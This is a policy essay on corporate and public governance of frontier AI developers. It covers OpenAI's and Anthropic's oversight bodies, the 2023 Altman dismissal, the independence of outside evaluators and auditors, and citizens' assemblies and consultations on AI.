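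Funding should come from a fixed levy on large developers, which would be safer than depending on an annual vote by legislators whom the companies lobby, or on gifts from the companies and their rivals. If OpenAI's revenue continued at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, a levy of 0.05 percent on that company alone would raise about $20 million a year. That would pay for 40 specialists at a total cost of $300,000 each and leave $8 million for computing, outside experts and intervenors. The office could not match what developers offer their best researchers, so it would probably hire some people who later want to join a company. Rules against owning shares in developers, and a waiting period before taking a job with one, would reduce the risk of conflicts of interest but also make recruitment harder.

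The hardest part would be deciding whose side to argue. Customers of an electricity company mostly want lower bills and a reliable supply, but the public is divided over AI. In the example of the 100 people, an office told to represent everyone could argue for an early release on behalf of the sixty or against it on behalf of the ten. Legislators could give the office a narrower duty to speak for people who bear the risks of testing and release without having agreed to them, since people who want the model sooner already have the developer to argue for them.

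## Trustees and outside examiners in AI companies

A company can act without waiting for legislators to create a public advocate. It can give people outside its management the legal power to remove its directors or stop a release, and it can let outsiders examine its models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both set up bodies with power over their boards, and in September 2026 both promised to admit outside evaluators.

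### The OpenAI Foundation's powers

The OpenAI Foundation has the right to appoint the company's directors through a special class of shares called Class N. The Foundation's own directors choose their successors, so neither investors nor the public has a vote.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) bars the company from doing six things without the Foundation's written approval: changing its stated mission, changing its governance guidelines, selling a material part of its assets, issuing more Class N shares, creating most other kinds of shares that vote on directors, and changing its charter in a way that particularly harms the Foundation's rights. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

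The company must give the Foundation whatever staff, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The safety committee could therefore borrow the company's engineers to check a model, though those engineers would be checking their own employer's work.

These powers are formally strong, but the two boards share so many directors that when the company asks for approval, mostly the same people make the request and decide on it. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training, provided by the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers, on the difference between their two roles. The Foundation's directors can also give up the Class N shares, which would end most of their powers.

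Some critics thought the Foundation deserved a much larger stake. Zvi Mowshowitz argued that fair compensation for what the nonprofit gave up would have left it with over half the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI says the Foundation's stake and its warrant for extra shares could make it the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success, but the Foundation may never receive any shares from the warrant.

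The attorneys general of California and Delaware can sue the Foundation's directors if they neglect their duty. California can take a dispute over the memorandum to a court in San Francisco, but a later attorney general could agree with OpenAI to end the memorandum. The directors owe duties to the nonprofit's "public beneficiaries", who have no general right to sue.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

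Anthropic began as an ordinary start-up with private investors and no charity to protect. It set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that customers and suppliers can bargain with it, but members of the public who might be harmed by its products cannot. The trustees are meant to make directors accountable to someone besides investors.

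Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Anthropic says trustees serve one-year terms and choose new trustees in consultation with the company. In 2026, OpenAI appointed one of the original five, the safety researcher Paul Christiano, to its nonprofit board. Few people have both the knowledge and the reputation for these jobs, so rival companies choose from the same small group.

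Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. At first it could elect one of five, and it was to gain more seats as time passed or the company reached certain milestones, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic reports that directors appointed by the Trust became a majority of the board when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. By the time the company went public in November 2026, the Trust could elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

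The founders also kept a great deal of power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes how the company divides votes among five classes of shares. The seven co-founders jointly hold one share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so four of them can outvote all the public shareholders together.

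Suppose the trustees believe that Anthropic is about to release a dangerous model. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they can act only through the board, so they can't directly stop the release or dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. They could replace the four directors they control with people who share their fears, and those four could outvote the other three to halt the release and, if necessary, dismiss Amodei.

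But the founders might respond by changing the Trust. From the start, Anthropic allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to alter the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rose as the Trust gained directors. Employees now have special shares that vote on a few such matters, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi says the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

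The founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. This weakens their financial motive to ignore the trustees but hardly removes it. Amodei's listed holding of about 245 million shares, including some options, was worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, so the unpledged fifth would be worth about $4 billion.

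The Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the nominating committee. Once most of the founders have left, their special share will disappear and directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so that a group of investors can't use one annual meeting to replace all the directors they elect. The trustees will then have far fewer rivals for control.

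| | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses new members | Existing directors | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic |
| Whom it can remove | Any director of the company | The four directors it elects |
| What it can veto | Six kinds of corporate change, and releases through its safety committee | No releases; it gets notice of some major changes |
| What it owns | About 23% of the company (estimate) and a warrant | One share with no financial rights |
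| What it may see | Board papers and safety information, through the committee's chair | Notice of some major corporate actions |
| Who can sue | Attorneys general, and some donors | Anthropic, and groups of large, long-standing shareholders |

Anthropic's trustees have less to gain from a high share price than OpenAI's Foundation does, but they have fewer direct powers. They are also harder for public officials to oversee, because the Trust is a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of named beneficiaries, and an attorney general's usual authority over charities doesn't obviously extend to it.

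Delaware law also lets shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation sue its directors for failing to weigh the public purpose, if they hold 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million was about 24,000 shares. Most people with that much stock bought it to make money, and someone harmed by an Anthropic model could not bring this claim without buying shares.

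### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board used its most important power on 17 November 2023. Four of its six directors, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman as chair. The bylaws let a majority remove any director without warning or a formal meeting. Four votes would not have been enough if the three directors who resigned earlier that year had stayed.

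The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" but gave no examples. It gave Microsoft almost no notice. Investors began pressing for Altman's return, while Microsoft offered to hire him, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. By 20 November, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed their letter and apologised for his part in the dismissal.

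Altman was back by 22 November. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him on the board.

The board had acted within its formal powers, but it lost because it couldn't make employees stay. If 97 percent of the staff had gone to Microsoft, the directors would have controlled a nonprofit with hardly anyone to carry out its mission. Employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal endangered a planned sale of their shares. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead the purchase, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

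The letter doesn't show how many employees signed for the money. Some admired Altman, and Toner later said that many feared retaliation if they didn't support him. The board's silence made it easy to assume that the directors had no good reason for firing him. Six months later Toner explained that Altman had withheld information about ChatGPT's release and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had misdescribed the company's safety processes. If the directors had said so on the first day, some employees and investors might have hesitated.

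The law firm WilmerHale investigated and concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI released no full report, so outsiders still can't check whether the board was right to remove him.

OpenAI has since changed its structure considerably. Its first plan would have let the company weigh commercial goals alongside its charitable mission, according to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, but the attorneys general made the mission come first on safety. The Foundation's six vetoes would not have helped the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, because nobody had successfully challenged their legal right to do so. They needed staff who were willing to work for someone else and a public account of what Altman had done.

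The safety committee's power to halt a release is probably easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive, because employees can accept a delay without choosing between their boss and the board. However, investors and the Foundation now have far more money at stake. Anthropic's trustees would face a similar problem with staff loyalty if they replaced the board, since the founders lead the employees who would have to accept the new directors.

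### Evaluators, auditors and certifiers

Trustees also depend on what managers tell them. Outside examiners can give them, and the public, a second source of information.

In his September essay, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer and check its systems before and after release. Anthropic has committed to admitting them, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On thezvi's reading of Anthropic's share offering documents, admitting evaluators is the only part of Amodei's plan that the company will carry out alone. Neither promise carries a legal penalty for breaking it. No law yet settles who chooses the evaluators, who pays them, what they may publish or what happens if a company removes them.

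Later that month, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A company that ignores it faces no legal penalty. Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Such a committee can ask awkward questions, but it can't replace an outside examiner because its members are company directors.

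To make private examiners more trustworthy, the 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Developers could choose whether to apply and would face no penalty for refusing. A certified developer would gain a defence if someone sued over an injury or damage the model caused. The certifiers would report each year to the legislature and the attorney general, who could withdraw approval from one that lost its independence. But developers could shop around for a lenient certifier, so one that rejected one model in ten would get more business than one that rejected three in ten.

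The version of AB 1405 that the State Assembly passed in 2025 would require auditors, from 1 January 2027, to join a public register before carrying out certain AI audits. It would also let people report an auditor's misconduct to the state. The register would list the auditors but not their findings, and the companies they examined would still hire and pay them.

In June 2026, Amodei went further than either bill in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he complained that politics was moving far too slowly for AI. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wrote that the transparency bills Anthropic had backed, including SB 315 in Illinois, were no longer enough. He wanted qualified third parties to test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make those dangers worse. Under his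 proposal, the government could then block dangerous new models and withdraw those already on sale.

### Five questions about an examiner's independence

A company can call almost anyone independent. To check whether an examiner is independent, outsiders should ask who can appoint and remove them, who sets their pay, what they may see, and who controls publication.

There is good experimental evidence that the way auditors are appointed and paid affects how honestly they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a system in which they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some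 of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from pay alone. It also relied on measurements that a second auditor could repeat, whereas two competent evaluators may disagree about whether an AI model would help a terrorist. An honest auditor can also miss a danger that nobody knows how to test for.

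Access is of little use to an outside examiner if the company decides what the examiner sees. If the company also controls publication, it can suppress bad reports and take credit for good ones. An examiner whom the company can dismiss at any time has a reason to be lenient, even under a generous contract.

| Form | Appointment | Pay | Access | Publication | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | Foundation's board | Foundation's wealth depends mainly on OpenAI shares | Board and safety information, through its chair | No general duty to publish its findings | Foundation's board |
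| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, consulting Anthropic | No financial stake in Anthropic | Notice of some major actions | No general duty to publish its findings | One-year terms; shareholders can change its powers |
| Embedded evaluators | No legal limit on the company's choice | No legal rule | Whatever the company grants | No legal duty | No legal protection |
| Auditor under the White House accord | No legal limit on the company's choice | No legal rule | Whatever the company grants | No legal duty | No legal protection |
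| SB 813 certifier (2025 version) | Developer chooses from an approved list | Subject to rules on conflicts of interest | Depends on the certifier's approved plan | Annual report to officials | Attorney general can withdraw approval |
| AB 1405 auditor (2025 version) | Company chooses from a register | Company | Depends on the audit | Auditor's details, not the findings | No protection from losing the client |

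None of them meets all five criteria. The Trust does best on pay, and OpenAI's committee does best on access. Embedded evaluators might be excellent, but only because a company chose good people and let them work. Outsiders should therefore have some confidence in a company with a record of publishing unwelcome findings, and much less in one that has never published any.

### Access without loyalty

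Developers can object that only insiders know enough to examine a frontier model. Insiders built it, know which tests failed and can tell a real warning from a harmless quirk. An outsider with a checklist might miss the danger and needlessly delay a useful product.

This is a good argument for letting examiners in, but a weak one for letting the company employ them. American nuclear regulation has separated access from employment for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission places at least two resident inspectors at each plant. They work there every day, watch the operators and can ask to see equipment and records, but they answer to the commission. The commission normally moves them after no more than seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. The industry pays most of the commission's costs through fees, but a plant's owner can't cut an inspector's salary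 over a report it dislikes.

Aviation shows the risk of relying on a company's own employees as examiners. Amodei wants AI regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve an aircraft design before airlines can use it. But the agency has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf, partly because they know the aircraft best. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators concluded that some of these employees had conflicts of interest and had failed to pass important information to the agency. Congress then gave the agency more control over who could do this work.

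AI developers could adopt the nuclear arrangement before a law requires it. An independent body could choose the evaluators and pay them from a common fund, like the levy that could support a public advocate. Evaluators would need the same access as that advocate and should question engineers without managers present. They could give the company 30 days to remove sensitive details from a report, but not to change its conclusions.

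The independent body would have the same recruitment problem as the advocate. Strict rules on shareholdings and later jobs would discourage some of the best candidates, so the body would have to decide how much expertise it was willing to lose.

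## Asking citizens directly: consultations, citizens' assemblies and company forums

An outside examiner can find out whether a model helps criminals break into banks, but has no special authority to say how much of that danger people should accept in return for the model's benefits, because the answer depends on what people value. Governments and companies have tried several ways of asking the public directly.

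### Four ways to ask

In an open consultation, a government department publishes a proposal or a list of questions, and anyone who hears about it can reply before the deadline. Officials write the questions, read the replies and decide what to do with them. In an opinion poll, the pollster chooses whom to ask, ideally at random, and publishes the percentage who gave each answer.

In a citizens' assembly, as *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes it, organisers invite a random sample of the population and hold a lottery among those who accept. The members then study the subject, discuss it in groups and agree on recommendations. Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen have made such assemblies a permanent part of city government. Companies have borrowed parts of all these methods for their own forums.

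| Method | Who takes part | Who frames the question | What happens to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultation | Anyone who hears of it and has time to reply | Officials | Officials read it and may publish a response |
| Opinion poll | A sample, ideally random | The pollster or the client | The pollster publishes it, and nobody has to act |
| Citizens' assembly | Winners of a lottery among people who accepted an invitation | The convener, though members may choose issues within the topic | A government receives it and can usually refuse |
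| Company forum | People whom the company or its contractor recruits | The company | The company decides |

An organiser can use several methods at once. Britain's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* combined polling, deliberative research and an open call for evidence so that it could compare the views of a cross-section of the public with those of the keenest respondents.

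### Three governments ask for comments

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared consultations on AI in Australia, the United States and Colombia. They counted and classified the replies, then looked for evidence that officials had used them.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | Models that anyone can download | A national AI roadmap |
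| Time to reply | About nine weeks in 2023 | About five weeks in 2024 | Nine days in 2024 |
| Replies | 510, of which 447 were public | 326 | 73 |
| Replies per million residents | About 19 | About 1 | About 1 |
| From individuals | 36% | 74% | Not comparable |
| From companies | 24% | 9% | 25% |
| From universities and researchers | 15% | 8% | 58% |
| From nonprofits | 14% | 5% | 4% |

The shares for Australia cover only the public replies. Colombia's form sorted people by the sector they worked in, so it does not show how many wrote as private citizens.

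Aaronson and Moreno blame the low numbers partly on poor publicity. Colombia's science ministry announced its consultation on social media only five days before it closed, and one respondent had trouble finding the draft roadmap. The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Australia did more, holding a virtual town hall for 345 people and a series of roundtables. Some people may also have been prompted to write by a public inquiry that reported during the Australian consultation. It had investigated "Robodebt", an automated scheme that unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients.

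Better publicity would produce more replies, but not necessarily more representative ones. If 1 percent of Americans had answered, officials would have received more than 3 million comments, all from people who cared enough to write. Many who wrote in 2024 had a stake in whether developers release their models openly, and anonymous commenters strongly favoured open release. A random sample of 1,000 people would be a better guide to public opinion than 3 million volunteers. Consultations are more useful for collecting facts and arguments that officials have missed, which a single well-informed letter can supply.

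The three governments also treated the comments differently. Alan Davidson, who headed the American agency, said in a speech six days before the deadline for comments that it had "listened to concerns". The agency's final report did not show how the comments had affected it. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after its consultation closed, and the roadmap had the same structure and content as the draft. The ministry told the researchers that its staff had analysed the comments carefully and included the relevant ones.

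Australia took five months to respond. Its report matched people's concerns with planned measures, replied to particular submissions, and announced a temporary group of experts to help design safeguards. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments was really responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, which at least gave reasons that critics could check. But public influence is hard to prove from published documents, because a government can credit the public with an idea it already had, or adopt a suggestion without saying where it came from.

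### Councils and seats for civil society

Some governments invite selected people to join an advisory council instead. For *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, some before and some after the state published its AI roadmap in July 2026. They also read 49 AI policy documents from 19 states.

The members gave four main reasons for the shape of the roadmap: AI was coming whether people liked it or not, the states that organised first would win, nobody could plan ten years ahead, and the public had to trust the technology. People introducing AI naturally start with such concerns, but someone who had lost a welfare payment because of a computer error might have started with how to appeal.

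Several members saw gaps in whom the council represented. One said that "the big gap is the average North Carolinian", and another said that the council had no activists, young people or residents who might object to a data centre near their homes. A third heard more from technology suppliers than from constituents. Other states had similar gaps. Kentucky's task force heard from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Salesforce. Washington State's attorney general acknowledged that the legislature had left Native American tribes off its task force, and he then added separate ways to consult them.

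Under North Carolina's rules, state agencies must notify people whom their AI systems may affect, but nobody can enforce this duty against the state. Gaikwad and colleagues found no rule in force that gave residents a specific right to challenge an AI system's part in a decision, though welfare claimants can still use the ordinary appeal. The researchers do not claim that a broader council would have produced such a right. The council could only advise, and members also blamed a shortage of staff and the need for legislation. The study drew on only nine interviews, so it is better evidence of how these members reasoned than of what state councils generally do.

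Only some countries give organised groups a formal role. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found that 73 of the 135 countries it examined had a national AI policy or an equivalent. Governments had consulted civil society organisations on 37 of these policies, and 25 of the policies gave such organisations a continuing role in participation or oversight. The index gives both 36 and 40 as the number of countries with a working channel of any kind, such as seats on an advisory body or a role in audits. Its data end in September 2025.

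A seat doesn't guarantee influence, and the organisation that fills it may not share the public's views. Governments also tend to draw on a small circle of specialists. The British government's advisory panel on its own use of AI, which is meant to bring together civil society, industry, academics and public servants, first met in March 2026 (Tennison, 2026, *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*). Its chair, Jeni Tennison, runs Connected by Data, a nonprofit that is also the interim secretariat of Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to give ordinary people a part in international AI governance. She may be an excellent choice, but the same few people can't represent everyone else.

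### Forty people in Lausanne

In November 2025 a research centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the selection of members in unusual detail. The Swiss statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses. From these, 734 people answered a questionnaire, and 177 of them were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers then drew 40 members by a lottery weighted to bring the group closer to the population in age, sex, education and politics.

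The questionnaire served as an opinion poll, and its results would be more useful to a government on some questions than on others. Ninety percent of respondents thought AI systems should always make clear that they are machines, which a government could act on. Seventy percent wanted public authorities to regulate AI strictly, but when asked who should have the main responsibility for governing it, 31 percent chose the Swiss government and 27 percent did not know. Kevin Frazier, introducing an interview with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (2026), similarly says that polls give only broad indications of how people would judge particular proposals.

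The assembly worked without using AI. Members spent the first day learning about the technology, then chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, more AI education, help for people who have to change careers, and labels for work made by humans. They also wanted limits on how far AI systems may make decisions by themselves.

The organisers' figures show how volunteering changed the group and how far the lottery corrected it.

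| Group | University education | On the political right | From the canton of Vaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 734 who answered | 44.0% | 11.2% | 17.3% |
| 177 who were willing to attend | 49.2% | 6.8% | 26.6% |
| 40 who attended | 37.5% | 8.1% | 22.5% |

The lottery brought in more people without degrees, but right-wing members were still slightly underrepresented. The lottery could not correct for traits the questionnaire didn't measure. About 2.5 percent of those invited were willing to attend, and they may have been more curious about AI, or more confident in public, than others of the same age and education. The members were also unusually regular voters.

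The convener was a university, which can't create a federal office or change copyright law, so the members depended on politicians who had not asked for their work. They presented it in the hope that it would be "well received".

### Assemblies that governments call

The European Commission convenes its own citizens' panels. One brought together about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries, who met for three sessions over three months and made 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. The Commission said the proposals would inform its work, which commits it to very little. AI was one of several topics, along with social media, education and crisis planning, so the members could hardly have examined any question about AI in detail.

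The Irish parliament's committee on AI recommended a citizens' assembly in December 2025, as one of 85 recommendations (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*). Its vice-chair repeated the call six months later, saying that the government "must" set one up (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In the same month, a report urged the British government to create a permanent citizens' assembly (University of Edinburgh, *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*). That report drew on an assembly of stakeholders, who already had a voice through their professional or organised interest in AI, rather than on an assembly of ordinary citizens.

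### What companies did with the answers

The exercise that Anthropic held with the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023 shows how much a company controls in its own forum. The American participants voted on proposed rules for a chatbot and could add their own. The organisers wrote the first rules to start the discussion, removed suggestions they thought irrelevant or unworkable, and merged similar ones. They then trained one small model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's. The two sets of rules overlapped by about half. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and the model trained on it showed less social bias in tests while performing about as well in language and mathematics.

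The exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's products. The company kept its own rules rather than adopting the public's, but in 2024 it added a principle about respecting disability rights to the rules for its Claude models and credited the exercise as the source.

Meta used a method closer to a citizens' assembly. In 2023 it worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab to gather 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for online discussions about chatbots. Participants read briefing material, talked in small groups, put questions to experts and answered the same survey before and after. Most accepted that a chatbot could behave like a human as long as users knew it was a chatbot. Stanford's involvement made the results more credible, but Meta chose the topic and kept the power to decide how to act on the results.

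OpenAI offers the clearest example of public input changing a company's rules. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to difficult requests and explain their choices. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found that they mostly matched. Where they differed, OpenAI rewrote some passages and rejected or postponed other changes.

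That is a real effect, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing what it did. But all three companies asked only how a chatbot should talk, not whether to release a more dangerous model, pause training or let investors earn unlimited profits. A company risks very little by consulting people only about how its chatbot talks, and it can still tell regulators that the public helped write the rules.

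There is some evidence that commercial aims shape consultation throughout the industry. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. These practitioners consulted outsiders mainly to serve customers better or comply with rules, whereas official guidance recommends consultation partly to give affected people more power. Most respondents came from a platform that pays people to take surveys, so they may not be typical of frontier developers. Even some supporters of public participation present it as good for business. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) argues that participation would bring AI closer to society's expectations, "ease anxiety, and boost adoption". Kris Rose, who works at IBM but writes for himself, may be right, but a forum meant to increase adoption is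 poorly suited to asking whether people want the product at all.

### The case for drawing lots

Choosing assembly members by lot can avoid the problem of motives, because the members have no seat to defend, no donors to please and usually no large holding in an AI company. As a group, they also resemble the population more closely than a council of experts does. If they study a question together, their conclusion is a reasonable estimate of what the whole population would think with the same time and information.

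Assembly members can have a personal stake in AI. A member may be a translator who fears for her job, or have a pension fund that owns Microsoft shares. But a lottery spreads these interests among the members roughly as they are spread among the public, whereas Leading the Future's main donors all had an interest in light regulation. An assembly is also hard to capture in advance, because nobody knows who will be in it. Its organisers, however, may want to please the government or company paying them so that they are hired again.

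How closely a randomly drawn assembly resembles the population depends on its size. In the example of the 100 people, ten would lose their savings after an early release. If such people make up the same share of a country, an assembly of 40 would include four of them on average and have only a 1.5 percent chance of including none. But a group that makes up 2 percent of the population would have no member in 45 percent of assemblies of 40, and in 5 percent of assemblies of 150. Small groups that bear most of a risk, such as people with a rare disability, may therefore need reserved seats or a chance to testify.

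Small assemblies can also get the majority wrong. Suppose 60 percent of well-informed citizens would support a pause in training. A randomly chosen assembly of 40 would have about a 7 percent chance of including fewer than 20 supporters, while an assembly of 150 would have less than a 1 percent chance of including fewer than 75. A narrow vote in a small assembly is therefore weak evidence of what most informed citizens would support, but a vote of 36 to 4 is strong evidence if the members were typical of the public to begin with.

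Assembly members will be less typical of the public if most of the people invited decline. Assemblies rely on volunteers, unlike American courts, which can compel people to serve on juries. Paying members, covering childcare and compensating employers would bring in people who couldn't otherwise give up four days. These measures would do little to attract people who think politics is pointless, whose opinions also count.

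### Who briefs the members

A typical group can still reach a distorted conclusion if it hears distorted evidence. Most members will know little about frontier models at the start, so whoever chooses the speakers and writes the briefing papers has great influence. In Lausanne, an AI research centre was the host, and one of the resulting proposals was long-term funding for research. Members may well have wanted that anyway, since survey respondents trusted universities more than other institutions. But a sceptic would be easier to persuade if a body with no stake in research budgets had organised the briefing.

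The difficulty is greater for frontier AI, because many of the best-informed experts work for developers or used to. Excluding them would leave members ignorant of how the systems work. The organisers could ask a developer, a competitor and a critical nonprofit to choose one speaker each, and let members question them together. As in court, each speaker would have a reason to point out what the others left out, and the members judging them would have no stake in the result. The organisers could also give members a budget to call their own witnesses.

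Members also need the power to challenge the question they are given. An assembly asked how to make Britain a leader in AI will produce different advice from one asked which uses of AI Britain should allow. The European panel's remit, by contrast, was too broad, which let the Commission choose from a long list of general recommendations. A better question would be about a decision that somebody must make by a certain date.

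### Can 150 people bind 67 million?

France tested how much authority an assembly can have. After the *gilets jaunes* protests, which began over fuel taxes, President Emmanuel Macron convened 150 people selected by lot to propose ways of cutting the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030. They met from October 2019 to June 2020. Macron had promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations.

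The members produced 149 proposals. Macron accepted all but three, rejecting a lower motorway speed limit, a tax on large dividends and a change to the constitution's preamble. His government then weakened many of the others. The members wanted to end domestic flights on routes a train could cover in under four hours, but parliament's 2021 law set the limit at two and a half hours, which spared most routes. A promised referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution never took place, because the two houses of parliament couldn't agree on the wording.

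In February 2021 the members of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate gave the government's treatment of their proposals an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. They had reason to feel misled, since Macron had promised more than he delivered. But his promise was questionable, because nobody had voted for the 150 members and the other 67 million people in France had no way of removing them. Members of parliament who changed the proposals were doing the job voters had elected them to do.

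Ireland handled the question of authority better by letting voters make the final decision. In 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended that the country relax its near-total ban on abortion. Parliament examined the proposal and called a referendum in 2018, in which 66 percent of voters agreed to remove the ban from the constitution. Few questions about AI are suitable for a referendum, because a model may be out of date before the campaign is over, but a parliament can also turn an assembly's advice into law.

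### Who speaks for other countries

A national assembly can legitimately advise its own government, but frontier AI developers affect people everywhere. An American panel might accept a risk of cyberattacks to gain an advantage over China, while people in Kenya would face the same attacks without the advantage. Forty residents of French-speaking Switzerland can't speak for German-speaking Switzerland or for people in other countries.

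International panels have to choose between representing people and representing countries. Malta has about 0.1 percent of the EU's population, so a European panel with 150 seats allocated by population would give it less than one. Giving every country a seat gives each Maltese citizen more weight than a German one. The problem is worse at the world level, where a 2021 global assembly on climate change had 100 members, or one for every 80 million people.

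Citizens' Track on AI proposes combining global deliberation with local assemblies, so that people can discuss AI where they live and pass their conclusions upwards. This would involve far more people, but somebody would have to summarise thousands of discussions, and that person would have much the same power as the person who briefs an assembly. Participants should therefore be able to read the summary and object before anyone presents it as their view.

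### A specific task and a compulsory reply

An assembly would be most useful for questions that remain after experts have done their work. It could decide how cautious a government should be when evaluators disagree, or which harms should stop a release even if most users would benefit. It should not have to estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon.

A citizens' assembly could also help the public advocate proposed for California with what would be its hardest problem, deciding whose side to take. Each year, 150 residents could hear from developers, workers, victims of fraud and independent evaluators, and then set the advocate's priorities. The advocate would still need the legal power and technical staff to pursue them, and people outside California would still need their own representation.

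The government should have to respond publicly to each recommendation within, say, 90 days, either accepting it and stating what it will do and by when, or explaining why it refuses. The assembly could meet again a year later to check on progress. A company that holds a forum could make the same commitment before anyone knows the result. For example, OpenAI could promise to publish an assembly's advice on its next major release and explain any departure from it. Members could not veto the release, but the company would find it harder to ignore them quietly.
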